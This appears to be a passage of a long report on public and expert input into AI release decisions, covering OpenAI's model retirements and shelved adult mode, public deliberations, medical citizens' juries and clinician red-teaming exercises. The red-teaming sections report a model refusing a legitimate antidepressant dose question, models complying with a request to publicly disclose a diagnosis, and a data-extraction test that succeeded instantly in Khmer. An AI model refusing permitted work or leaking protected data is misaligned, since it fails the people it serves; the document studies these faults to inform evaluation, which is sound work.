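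Because of the protest, paying users kept GPT-4o for another six months, and OpenAI credits their feedback with shaping the personality of two later models and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The company used the objections to improve the design but kept the decision for itself, much as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council. The same dispute has since begun over ChatGPT's older voice modes. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire them on 11 December, and users started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), to ask the company to keep both the old and new versions.

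### Adult mode and the well-being council

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, and said that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". Hours earlier, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) had introduced a new advisory body of researchers and clinicians in fields such as psychology, child health and digital mental health. OpenAI did not appoint anyone to speak for users, teenagers or parents.

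The council's role is advisory. It can raise questions and help define healthy use of AI, but OpenAI had said in September that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". Neither announcement requires OpenAI to publish or answer the council's advice.

OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for adult mode in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story. The members argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it would go ahead despite their concerns.

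Strong evidence supported the worry about minors. At one stage of testing, OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages wrongly classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. The company estimated that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If that error rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million as adults, though many would never ask for erotica.

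OpenAI could lower that rate by requiring stronger evidence of age, but the system would shut out more adults. As with Amsterdam's measure of fairness, the choice depends on which error matters more. OpenAI could have asked parents, teenagers and adult users to help set a maximum error rate before it planned a launch date.

OpenAI's employees had also warned of risks including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. The company was struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes of abuse. It planned to permit only text, which a spokesperson compared to "smut" and distinguished from pornography. It was also training its models to discourage exclusive emotional bonds.

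According to the #keep4o campaigners, Altman first promised the feature for December 2025. OpenAI then aimed for the first quarter of 2026, but in early March it postponed the launch again, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. Android Authority reports that OpenAI wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides.

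The council got the outcome it wanted, but it is unclear how much its advice contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists advisers among those who pushed back. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, drawing on the same Financial Times story, describes criticism from investors and resistance inside the company as decisive. Investors can withhold money and employees can leave, but the council could only advise, and it had already done so in January without effect.

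Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that by 6 September 2026 OpenAI had still not set a launch date for adult content, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic material. In August, while facing lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, the company introduced a version for teenagers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests using more than 4,000 prompts before and after that launch. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay, but parents' accounts received no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, and the institute rated the product an unacceptable risk. Even protections that work presumably won't apply to a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult.

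Because OpenAI never launched adult mode, nobody can check the council's predictions against results. The 12% error rate supports the council's objection about minors, at least for the system as tested. Its fear of emotional dependence is plausible but unproven. The members may have given too little weight to adults who wanted the feature and would not have been harmed by it. Some of those adults were in the #keep4o movement, which counted the missing adult mode among OpenAI's broken promises. They had no seat on the council, and experts on well-being are not an obvious choice to argue for people's freedom to take risks.

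### What a click or a petition leaves out

Suppose a lonely man talks to GPT-4o every evening. He gives a thumbs-up to a reply that takes his side in a quarrel with his sister, and when OpenAI announces the model's retirement, he signs the petition. If he then had a week to read the evidence on dependence, hear from other users and discuss the alternatives, he might ask OpenAI to keep the model but have it challenge him more, or he might still want it exactly as it was. We can't tell which from his thumbs-up and signature, because nobody had asked him to consider the question.

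The click records what he liked at that moment. Clicks are easy to collect from millions of people and useful for finding replies that annoy them, but they do not distinguish a passing pleasure from a lasting benefit. Signing the petition takes more effort and expresses a view on whether the model should stay. But petitions attract the most committed people and offer only one position to sign. Usage figures cover everyone who uses the product but do not measure how much it matters to them.

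None of this data includes his sister. She does not use ChatGPT, so she cannot rate the reply that encouraged her brother to stop speaking to her. She also would have had no reason to follow a hashtag about model retirements. A larger A/B test would still leave her out, because it would only add more users.

OpenAI could have asked better questions without giving anyone a veto. Before the April launch, it could have shown a random sample of users whole conversations, including some about medication and money, and asked whether they would want a struggling friend to receive such replies. Clinicians testing the model might have spotted the danger sooner than users would. Much of the disagreement over retiring GPT-4o and over adult mode was about values. For those decisions, a public deliberation could have given users, relatives, parents and people who avoid chatbots time to reach a considered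 view together.

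## Public deliberations on AI: what people were asked and what changed

Since 2023, AI companies have paid for several exercises in which members of the public helped decide how AI should behave. Some were quick online votes, and others were public deliberations, in which selected people receive information and discuss a question before giving their views. Judging by the questions the organisers published, no company asked participants whether it should release a product. Citizens' juries on medical AI, run by universities and patient organisations, came closer because jurors could set conditions for using a system at all.

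### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. A model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then makes such replies more likely. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write the list.

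For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, and sent them to a website with the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote the popular ones as principles. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

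The team then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two performed equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

Participants received no expert briefing and had no discussion, so nobody could measure whether more information changed their opinions. The method also could not have handled an objection to release. Even if someone had written "The AI should not be released until doctors have tested it" and thousands had agreed, the statement could not have been used to choose between two replies.

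### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI took part in a similar exercise in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes how a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked endings to a sentence about "making AI safe for the public". OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results, which is more than Amsterdam promised its Participation Council.

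In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic input. It suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice, and whether a model that analyses photographs should be allowed to identify people's emotions or race. The photograph question comes close to a decision on release, since the answer could keep a feature out of a product. But OpenAI said in its call for proposals that, for now, the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions. Several teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. This would be a serious problem for release decisions, because a company could keep asking until it got the answer it wanted.

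OpenAI formed a team to continue the work, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the team's main result so far. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four replies to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. Participants had to read English. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

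The company used the disagreements to draft changes to its rules. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood their views.

OpenAI acknowledges a limit of the method that matters for the dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode. Participants judged replies containing erotica without being asked to consider children's safety or emotional dependence, the two dangers that worried the company's well-being council. A person could reasonably prefer an erotic reply in one conversation between adults and still oppose launching the feature while the age checks misclassify one minor in eight. OpenAI concluded that it needs methods that give participants more context and more time to deliberate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continued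 investment in this kind of public feedback as a way to keep people in control of how AI is used and behaves.

### The Stanford forums

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a slower method, Deliberative Polling. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. Meta has paid for a series of these forums.

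Meta's 2023 Community Forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. They came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. There were two online sessions, and Democracy Technologies reports that they covered the principles that should guide how chatbots give advice, and how chatbots should interact with people and help people interact with each other. Stanford's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, provided users know about it. Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* identifies the same condition as a recurring theme of Meta's forums.

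The latest completed round was in November 2025 and covered AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for this round. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a total of 503 participants in nationally representative samples from the United States and India. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing material for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions.

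Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical and financial ones. During deliberation they became open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to be told when they were dealing with an agent.

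A company could easily turn these answers into conditions for release, for example by promising not to launch an agent that moves money until testers have confirmed that it always asks first. In comments published with the results, Cohere and Meta praised the exercise but did not name any product they would change, delay or drop. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of work the company was already doing.

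Stanford announced another forum for 2026 with more companies. It also held a symposium in July, and its Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists the "challenges and obstacles people face in adopting AI" among its subjects. Researchers can study that question fairly, but the wording implies that refusing to use AI is a difficulty to overcome, when it may be a sensible judgement about the product.

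### How the questions ruled out a "no"

The wording of each exercise settled in advance that the product would exist:

| Exercise | Task or question | What was already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" | There will be a chatbot |
| OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | Finish a sentence about "making AI safe for the public" | The public will have AI |
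| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | "What principles should guide how AI chatbots offer guidance and advice?" | Chatbots will give advice |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Rank four replies to a prompt | ChatGPT will reply |
| Six companies and Stanford, 2025 | "How should AI agents be used?" | People will use agents |

Ranking four replies always produces a winner, even when the participant dislikes all of them. The question "How should AI agents be used?" let people object to particular uses, and participants did, but someone who thought the whole technology was premature had no natural place to say so.

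The companies had practical reasons to ask about rules of behaviour. Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots were already on the market, but their rules could still be changed. Seeking advice on an unreleased model would also have meant showing it to hundreds of strangers. Because the exercises didn't ask about release, they are not evidence of public consent to any launch.

Other organisers have asked the wider question without difficulty. In June 2017 a Scottish citizens' jury considered whether researchers should have access to an archive of newborn babies' blood samples. *Feasibility and ethics of using data from the Scottish newborn blood spot archive for research* gives the question as whether access would "be in the public interest, and, if so, under what conditions". The jurors could refuse access or attach conditions to it.

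### The Australian jury on AI in health care

In 2023 researchers at the University of Wollongong convened a national citizens' jury to decide under what circumstances, "if any", Australian health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of the jury.

The organisers posted invitations to 6,000 randomly selected households. People who developed AI or worked in clinical jobs could not join. Of those invited, 109 eligible people responded (1.8%), and an algorithm picked jurors from these to match the population on gender, age, ancestry, education and location. Thirty took part and 28 stayed to the end. Each juror received A$1,015, for a total of about A$30,000 before travel, hotels and staff.

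The process lasted 18 days, 15 of them online and three in Sydney. Jurors watched talks by four experts on how AI works, how diagnosis works, and the benefits and risks of combining them. They sent the experts questions, studied four examples and drafted recommendations in their own words. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors.

The jury made 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. It called access to medical AI a right of all Australians, but wanted a national charter and an independent body to manage it, training for staff before they use a system, and guidelines that respect patients' choice to refuse AI. The tenth recommendation was that regulators should approve an AI system only if it performs at least as well as current standard practice, and that the system should keep meeting that standard in use.

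The jury's rule is close to a release threshold, and none of the company exercises produced anything like it, but it leaves out how performance should be measured. Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 60 of them have cancer. Radiologists find 48 of the cancers and call back 400 healthy women for more tests, while an AI system finds 50 and calls back 600. The AI finds two more cancers but puts 200 more healthy women through a frightening fortnight. Someone has to decide which matters more before the jury's rule can be applied, as Amsterdam had to do when it chose a measure of fairness. The jury had little time for such detail, and its question covered every disease.

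In 2025 some of the organisers evaluated the jury with a colleague from their own research centre, whom they had invited to give an independent view. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and that support for AI also increased. Jurors rated their own knowledge, but recordings of the discussions show them using the evidence and weighing one aim against another. Nearly a third thought they had too little time, although each spent at least 24 hours on the jury. Three did not think everyone had an equal chance to speak.

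The organisers had also failed to tell jurors who chose the evidence. That matters because all four people who supplied the talks were members of the research team. They reviewed each other's drafts, which probably caught errors, but an opponent of medical AI might have chosen different examples.

### Other juries, and what governments did with them

The Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry ran a similar jury from September to December 2024. Its 24 members made 25 recommendations over 12 weeks (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). They wanted strong legislation and regulation, and also called AI a "defining opportunity for Ireland" (The Irish Times, 2025, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*).

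Conditions that suit medicine may not suit other fields. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British juries held in 2019. Each jury had 18 people and spent five days on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. The jurors considered several uses of AI and put accuracy first only in the medical ones. A patient with a suspected stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis, whereas a job applicant may need an explanation to challenge a rejection.

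None of these juries could make binding decisions, and their effect on policy is hard to trace. Stacy Carter, who led the Australian jury, said in the University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?* that the jury's recommendations had informed a national policy roadmap on AI in health care and that her team had shared them with government agencies. The roadmap is itself only advisory. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that few relevant policymakers took part, and think the jury would have had more influence if the officials responsible had taken part and promised to respond.

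*What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (Leighninger, 2026) looks back on more than three decades of public deliberations and finds that technically excellent ones often have no effect on policy, while more modest ones sometimes change it. Recent organisers have tried to link deliberations more closely to the bodies that make the decisions. In Snohomish County, Washington, the county government invited 40 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends on how it should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. As a deployer of AI, the county can act on their advice itself. In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has gathered the views of patients and the public for its recommendations to the medicines and devices regulator, which can keep a product off the market.

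### Breast screening: conditions from the people screened

Researchers in Australia have put more specific questions to women of screening age. For *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) held eight discussion groups with 40 women in 2022. The process was much less intensive than a jury. Each woman spent about two and a half hours on it, including three short videos and a 90-minute online discussion, and received A$150.

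In Australia's public programme two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. The women compared four ways of adding AI:

- AI assists the radiologists, who still read every image.
- AI replaces one of the two radiologists.
- AI sorts the images and clears the lowest-risk ones without a radiologist.
- AI works alone.

The participants all rejected AI working alone but disagreed about the other options. They set four conditions for using AI at all: humans must keep control, good evidence must first show that it improves accuracy, women must have time to become familiar with the technology, and the reasons for the change must outweigh its costs. Some suspected that the shortage of radiologists was an excuse for cutting costs.

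They also disagreed about how accurate AI would have to be. Some accepted the same standard as radiologists, some named 95% to 99%, and others wanted 100%. Choosing the middle answer would leave unclear which errors were acceptable. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time but find no cancers. A group asked to set a threshold therefore needs someone to explain the different kinds of error first, and then needs to set a limit for each.

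Rough (2026) reports in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* that the New South Wales programme has since decided to replace one of the two first readers with software for all first-time screening mammograms. A staged rollout had led to 20% fewer women being called back. The decision fits much of what the women asked for, since a radiologist still reads every image and the change came gradually, but they were split on this option. Fewer callbacks are an improvement only if the programme finds as many cancers as before. The women wanted evidence of accuracy before the change, and some insisted that they did not want to be test subjects. There is no sign that the programme consulted these groups, so its managers may have
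 been similarly cautious for their own reasons.

### Who should be in the room

People who are likely to be harmed by a system can object that a random sample of the public gives them too little voice. Suppose 2% of a city's adults apply for welfare each year and the city picks 30 jurors at random to judge a fraud algorithm. The chance that the jury includes no applicants is about 55%. If it includes one, that person has to explain to the other 29 what a home visit by an investigator is like, and can then be outvoted by people who will never have one. Even a sample of 500 would include only about ten applicants, and if it were split into small groups, most of them would still be the only applicant in their group.

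A panel of the people most affected has its own weaknesses. It may have firm views before it meets, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, and its members may differ from others in the same position. Affected people also disagree among themselves. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a survey of 802 Australians eligible for screening, found 42% strongly against AI, 40% positive if it improves accuracy and 18% concerned. A panel drawn from one of these groups would misrepresent the other two. People who aren't eligible for screening also have interests, because taxpayers fund it and other patients need the radiologists' time.

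One reply is to oversample, giving a group more seats than its share of the population. Frost and colleagues note that guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, accept this in some cases. The Scottish jury on blood samples had extra quotas for parents of children under five and for people with a family history of a medical condition. Oversampling brings affected people's experience into the discussion, but how much power it gives them depends on the voting rule. If approval needs 24 votes out of 30, as in the Australian jury, seven welfare applicants voting together can block it. If stopping a system takes 24 votes, they need 17 others to join them. So before organisers argue about the number of seats, they should settle what happens if the jury doesn't agree.

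Another reply is to hold separate panels. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes a British jury that met in 2022 to consider the use of cancer patients' data. Ten radiotherapy patients and carers had first spent a day on the subject, and their conclusions shaped the questions for the jury, a larger group of patients, carers and members of the public. The patients could talk without having to persuade healthy people, and the jury could later weigh their concerns against other interests. A separate panel would also have suited the breast screening research. Popic and colleagues excluded women who had had breast cancer or had seen it in close family or friends, because that experience changes how people see screening. This gave a clearer picture of ordinary participants' views, but it removed anyone who could describe a missed cancer. A separate group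 could have supplied that knowledge without its views being taken as typical.

When the affected group is large and easy to list, it is simpler to select jurors at random from within it. A screening programme has the names of the women it invites, and a welfare office has those of its applicants. A random draw would reach people who belong to no campaign or charity. They could still decline, however, and the Australian jury's response rate was only 1.8%, so the volunteers could differ greatly from everyone else. Matching volunteers to the wider group on age and education does not guarantee that their opinions will match. Some theorists would instead choose jurors for their range of views, but critics reply that people form their views partly through discussion, so an interview beforehand cannot capture those views.

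For a welfare algorithm or a screening programme, the best of these arrangements seems to be a separate panel of affected people, followed by a mixed jury that oversamples them. This costs more and takes longer than a panel or jury alone. It is harder to design for a general chatbot, because nobody has a list of the people a chatbot might harm.

### Would the public decide better?

A jury can answer a yes-or-no question about a medical service. In Italy, jurors considered whether the national health service should discourage PSA testing, a blood test for prostate cancer, for men aged 55 to 69. The test finds some dangerous cancers early but also leads to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports that the jury advised discouraging the test, and that support for it among male jurors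 fell from 100% beforehand to 12% afterwards.

Such a large shift shows that people will give up a view about their own bodies when they hear the evidence. It also shows how much depends on who selects that evidence. A company that prepared the briefing for a jury on its own product would have a strong interest in the result. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation on Colorado's AI law that used control groups, with 202 participants nationally and 52 from the state. Comparing participants with people who did not deliberate helps separate the effect of the event from that of the week's news, but it cannot distinguish learning from the effect of a slanted briefing.

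Later results could show whether the Italian jurors had misjudged how often screening leads to an early diagnosis or an unnecessary operation, but could not prove that they had weighed one against the other correctly. Specialists disagree about cancer screening too, and *Mammography screening*, a Danish study, attributes this to differences in values as well as in how they read the evidence.

Nobody has yet tested whether jurors notice dangers in AI systems that experts miss, or whether they reject good systems more often. Researchers could find out by taking medical systems that hospitals adopted some years ago, giving several juries and several expert panels only the evidence available at the time, and asking each group whether to release, delay or refuse each system. They could then compare the answers with the errors the systems later made. The comparison would be incomplete, because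 there is no record of the patients who might have been helped by systems that hospitals refused.

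## Red-teaming by clinicians and other expert users

A hospital considering an AI system can ask the doctors or other specialists who would use it to red-team it, which means trying to make it fail. Unlike a jury, which deliberates, these testers use the system themselves and report examples of what went wrong. Methods and figures from several large exercises have been published since the start of 2025. The testers found many faults, but they rarely had any power over release and often disagreed about what counted as a fault.

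### How an exercise runs

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Stanford University in which 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals tested ChatGPT. Participants sat at tables that each had at least one person with medical expertise and one with technical expertise. The clinicians supplied realistic and ethically awkward cases, and the engineers knew how to word requests so that the model was more likely to make mistakes.

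The organisers gave participants invented patient notes and also let them make up their own cases. They asked for difficult prompts that would expose faults but could also come up in real medical care. The rules barred participants from telling the model that it was a racist doctor, for example.

Participants first graded the answers for danger to patients, disclosure of private information, factual errors and bias. Six medical students then rechecked every answer. Two judged each one, a third broke ties, and the reviewers agreed on a final label. The researchers published those labels but not how often the first two reviewers had disagreed, so readers can't tell how many of the faults were arguable.

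The researchers put 376 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate. The share was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o, which they tested later on the same prompts. Only 71 answers, just under 5% of the total, contained advice that could harm someone who followed it. The published examples of inappropriate answers also include one that was too cautious, in which GPT-4 refused to give an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old woman.

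For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer and a newer version did not, so a good result for one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform. Developers have since replaced all four versions.

The Stanford exercise produced a public set of prompts that anyone can try on later models. A report for someone deciding on release would need more detail on each serious fault: the prompt and the answer, the harm that could follow, how often the fault recurs when testers repeat the prompt, and any disagreement among the reviewers.

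### What specialists noticed

Testers who lack the right background will miss some faults. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise in which the agency, which regulates and promotes digital industry, invited 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. One tester asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The tester flagged this as repeating racial stereotypes about vice, which a reader in California could easily have missed.

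The language testers use can also affect what they find. IMDA's next exercise, the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), tested whether simulated apps would leak protected data. One participant needed more than an hour to extract the data from one app in English, but got it immediately in Khmer.

Reviewers' medical training helped in a similar way at Stanford. GPT-4 cited three papers for its advice on a patient's chronic pain. All three existed, but a reviewer found that none supported the advice, and one was a trial of treatments for depression. In another case, the model ruled out a type of heart attack because a woman's heart trace lacked the usual sign. The reviewer pointed out that the sign may appear only on a later trace.

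The clinicians' scenarios also showed how much the models' responses depended on the form of the request. When testers asked whether it was appropriate to leave a patient's medical information in a public place, the models advised against it. But GPT-4 complied when a tester asked it to draft a letter telling a man he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace.

There is some direct evidence that clinicians catch faults that automated scoring misses. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios written by three clinicians in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026). GPT-5 scored the answers, and human reviewers then checked 760 of them, including all the high-risk ones. In cases involving suicidal thoughts, chest pain or drug interactions, GPT-5 tended to overrate answers that sounded kind but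 left out an essential safety step.

Feier and colleagues do not report how many scores the reviewers changed, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, a medical AI vendor, and GPT-5 was both the first judge and one of the models tested, finishing second. Still, an average score is a poor basis for release, because a model can do well overall and fail completely on a particular scenario. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario.

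None of these exercises compared how many problems specialists and ordinary testers found in the same models in the same amount of time. Clinicians may well find more medical errors, but nobody has measured how many more. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) expect members of the public to uncover failures and unintended uses that experts do not anticipate. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped to run the first Singapore exercise, so they have an interest in this kind of testing. Their expectation is still reasonable, because a doctor describing chest pain to a chatbot will mention the details that matter for a diagnosis, whereas a frightened patient may leave them out.

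### How often the experts disagreed

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages, written as if by people with mental-health problems. The answers came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written each one. They trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm.

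The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between the raters or from error. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists' figure was 0.27 overall and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for individual qualities. Answers about suicide and hallucinations, where a mistake could be most dangerous, produced some of the widest disagreement.

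These figures may slightly overstate the disagreement. If all four models give fairly similar answers, there is little real variation to detect, so the correlation between raters will be low even when their scores are close. On average, scores differed from the group's mean by only about half a point.

That can't explain the scores for boundaries, which measure how clearly the chatbot sets out its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter one said that a chatbot should explicitly remind people that it is an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it did not claim to be a therapist and suggested professional help.

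Suppose a developer had set a release threshold of 3 for boundaries. The models would pass on the lenient psychiatrist's average of 3.8 and fail on the strict one's 2.1, so the choice of psychiatrist would determine the result. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging scores across experts produces a standard that none of them holds. Whoever decides on release would learn more from the two positions and the reasons for them. The study had only three raters, so it can't show how psychiatrists in general would divide.

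OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a larger exercise with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote model answers, gave advice and rated replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to people with serious mental-health problems. They judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, depending on the type of problem. The experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, somewhat more often than in the smaller exercise.

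Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two clinicians who each called 70% of replies desirable without reading them would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). On that assumption, 74% agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. This level of agreement is enough to show that one model is clearly better than another, but not to settle whether a particular reply is acceptable.

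In the first Singapore exercise, trained annotators accepted 1,335 (60%) of the 2,209 answers that testers had flagged as biased. Part of the gap may come from the competition's scoring, which gave testers points for successful attempts and so a reason to submit doubtful ones.

### Why a list of faults cannot settle the decision

In a US Defense Department pilot, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three models as medical advisers and as tools for summarising patients' notes. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. Officials disclosed little about these findings, and the article does not give the number of answers the testers read, so readers can't tell how often the models went wrong. A total of 800 findings would be a bad result for 2,000 answers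 but a fairly good one for 100,000.

IMDA reports that annotators confirmed bias in 49% of the English answers that testers flagged. That percentage can't be applied to all the models' answers, because testers had no reason to flag harmless ones.

Even a proper failure rate describes only the prompts that testers chose. Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that answers staff questions about medicines. Clinicians write 400 prompts designed to make it fail, and it gives 80 bad answers, or 20%. Staff would ask it 10,000 questions a week. If 100 of those are as hard as the test prompts, the assistant will get about 20 of them wrong. If it also gets 0.1% of the easier questions wrong, that adds about 10, for a total of 30 bad answers, or 0.3%. But if 3,000 of the weekly questions are that hard, the same assistant, with the same 20% test result, will give about 607 bad answers, or 6.1%.

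The decision also depends on what staff would do without the assistant. Suppose they currently look things up and get 2% of the answers wrong, or 200 a week. If they followed the assistant every time, weekly errors would fall to 30 in the first hospital and rise to 600 in the second. A tester who spends an afternoon trying to break the assistant doesn't see how many errors staff already make or how much time the assistant would save them.

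A clean test result also does not rule out bad answers. If the clinicians had found none in 400 prompts, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 0.7%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb.

Evidence from ordinary use can fill some of these gaps. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet the system made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of patient visits. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least in part in 59% of those visits, or about 46 of every 1,000 visits overall. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result. A red team could have found the type of error, most often an unsuitable medicine, but not how often clinicians would follow the harmful advice.

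OpenAI warns that the error rates from its hardest mental-health tests do not represent ordinary conversations. It estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million users, so a developer can't dismiss a dangerous fault just because the situation is rare.

Schwartz and colleagues recommend combining red-teaming with field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system for days or weeks under partly controlled conditions. Red-teaming identifies the failures, and the field test measures how often they occur in regular use. They also suggest that red-teaming can inform the decision about whether to release a system by showing where it stops being reliable. The hospital might then release its assistant to answer questions about side effects but not to calculate doses.

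### Whether testers could delay a launch

The testers' influence depended partly on whether anyone still had a release decision to make:

| Exercise | State of the system | Use of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Already released | A public set of test prompts |
| US Defense Department | Not yet in use for the two medical tasks | Test data for judging future suppliers, and a guide for other parts of the department |
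| Singapore, 2024 | Already released | A baseline and material for automated tests |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5 already released | An update to the model and extra tests for later ones |

None of the published accounts describes testers having a right to stop or postpone a release. The Defense Department came closest to having a decision that testers could influence. It could turn its test data into a release threshold by requiring suppliers to reach a particular score, but DefenseScoop mentions no such score.

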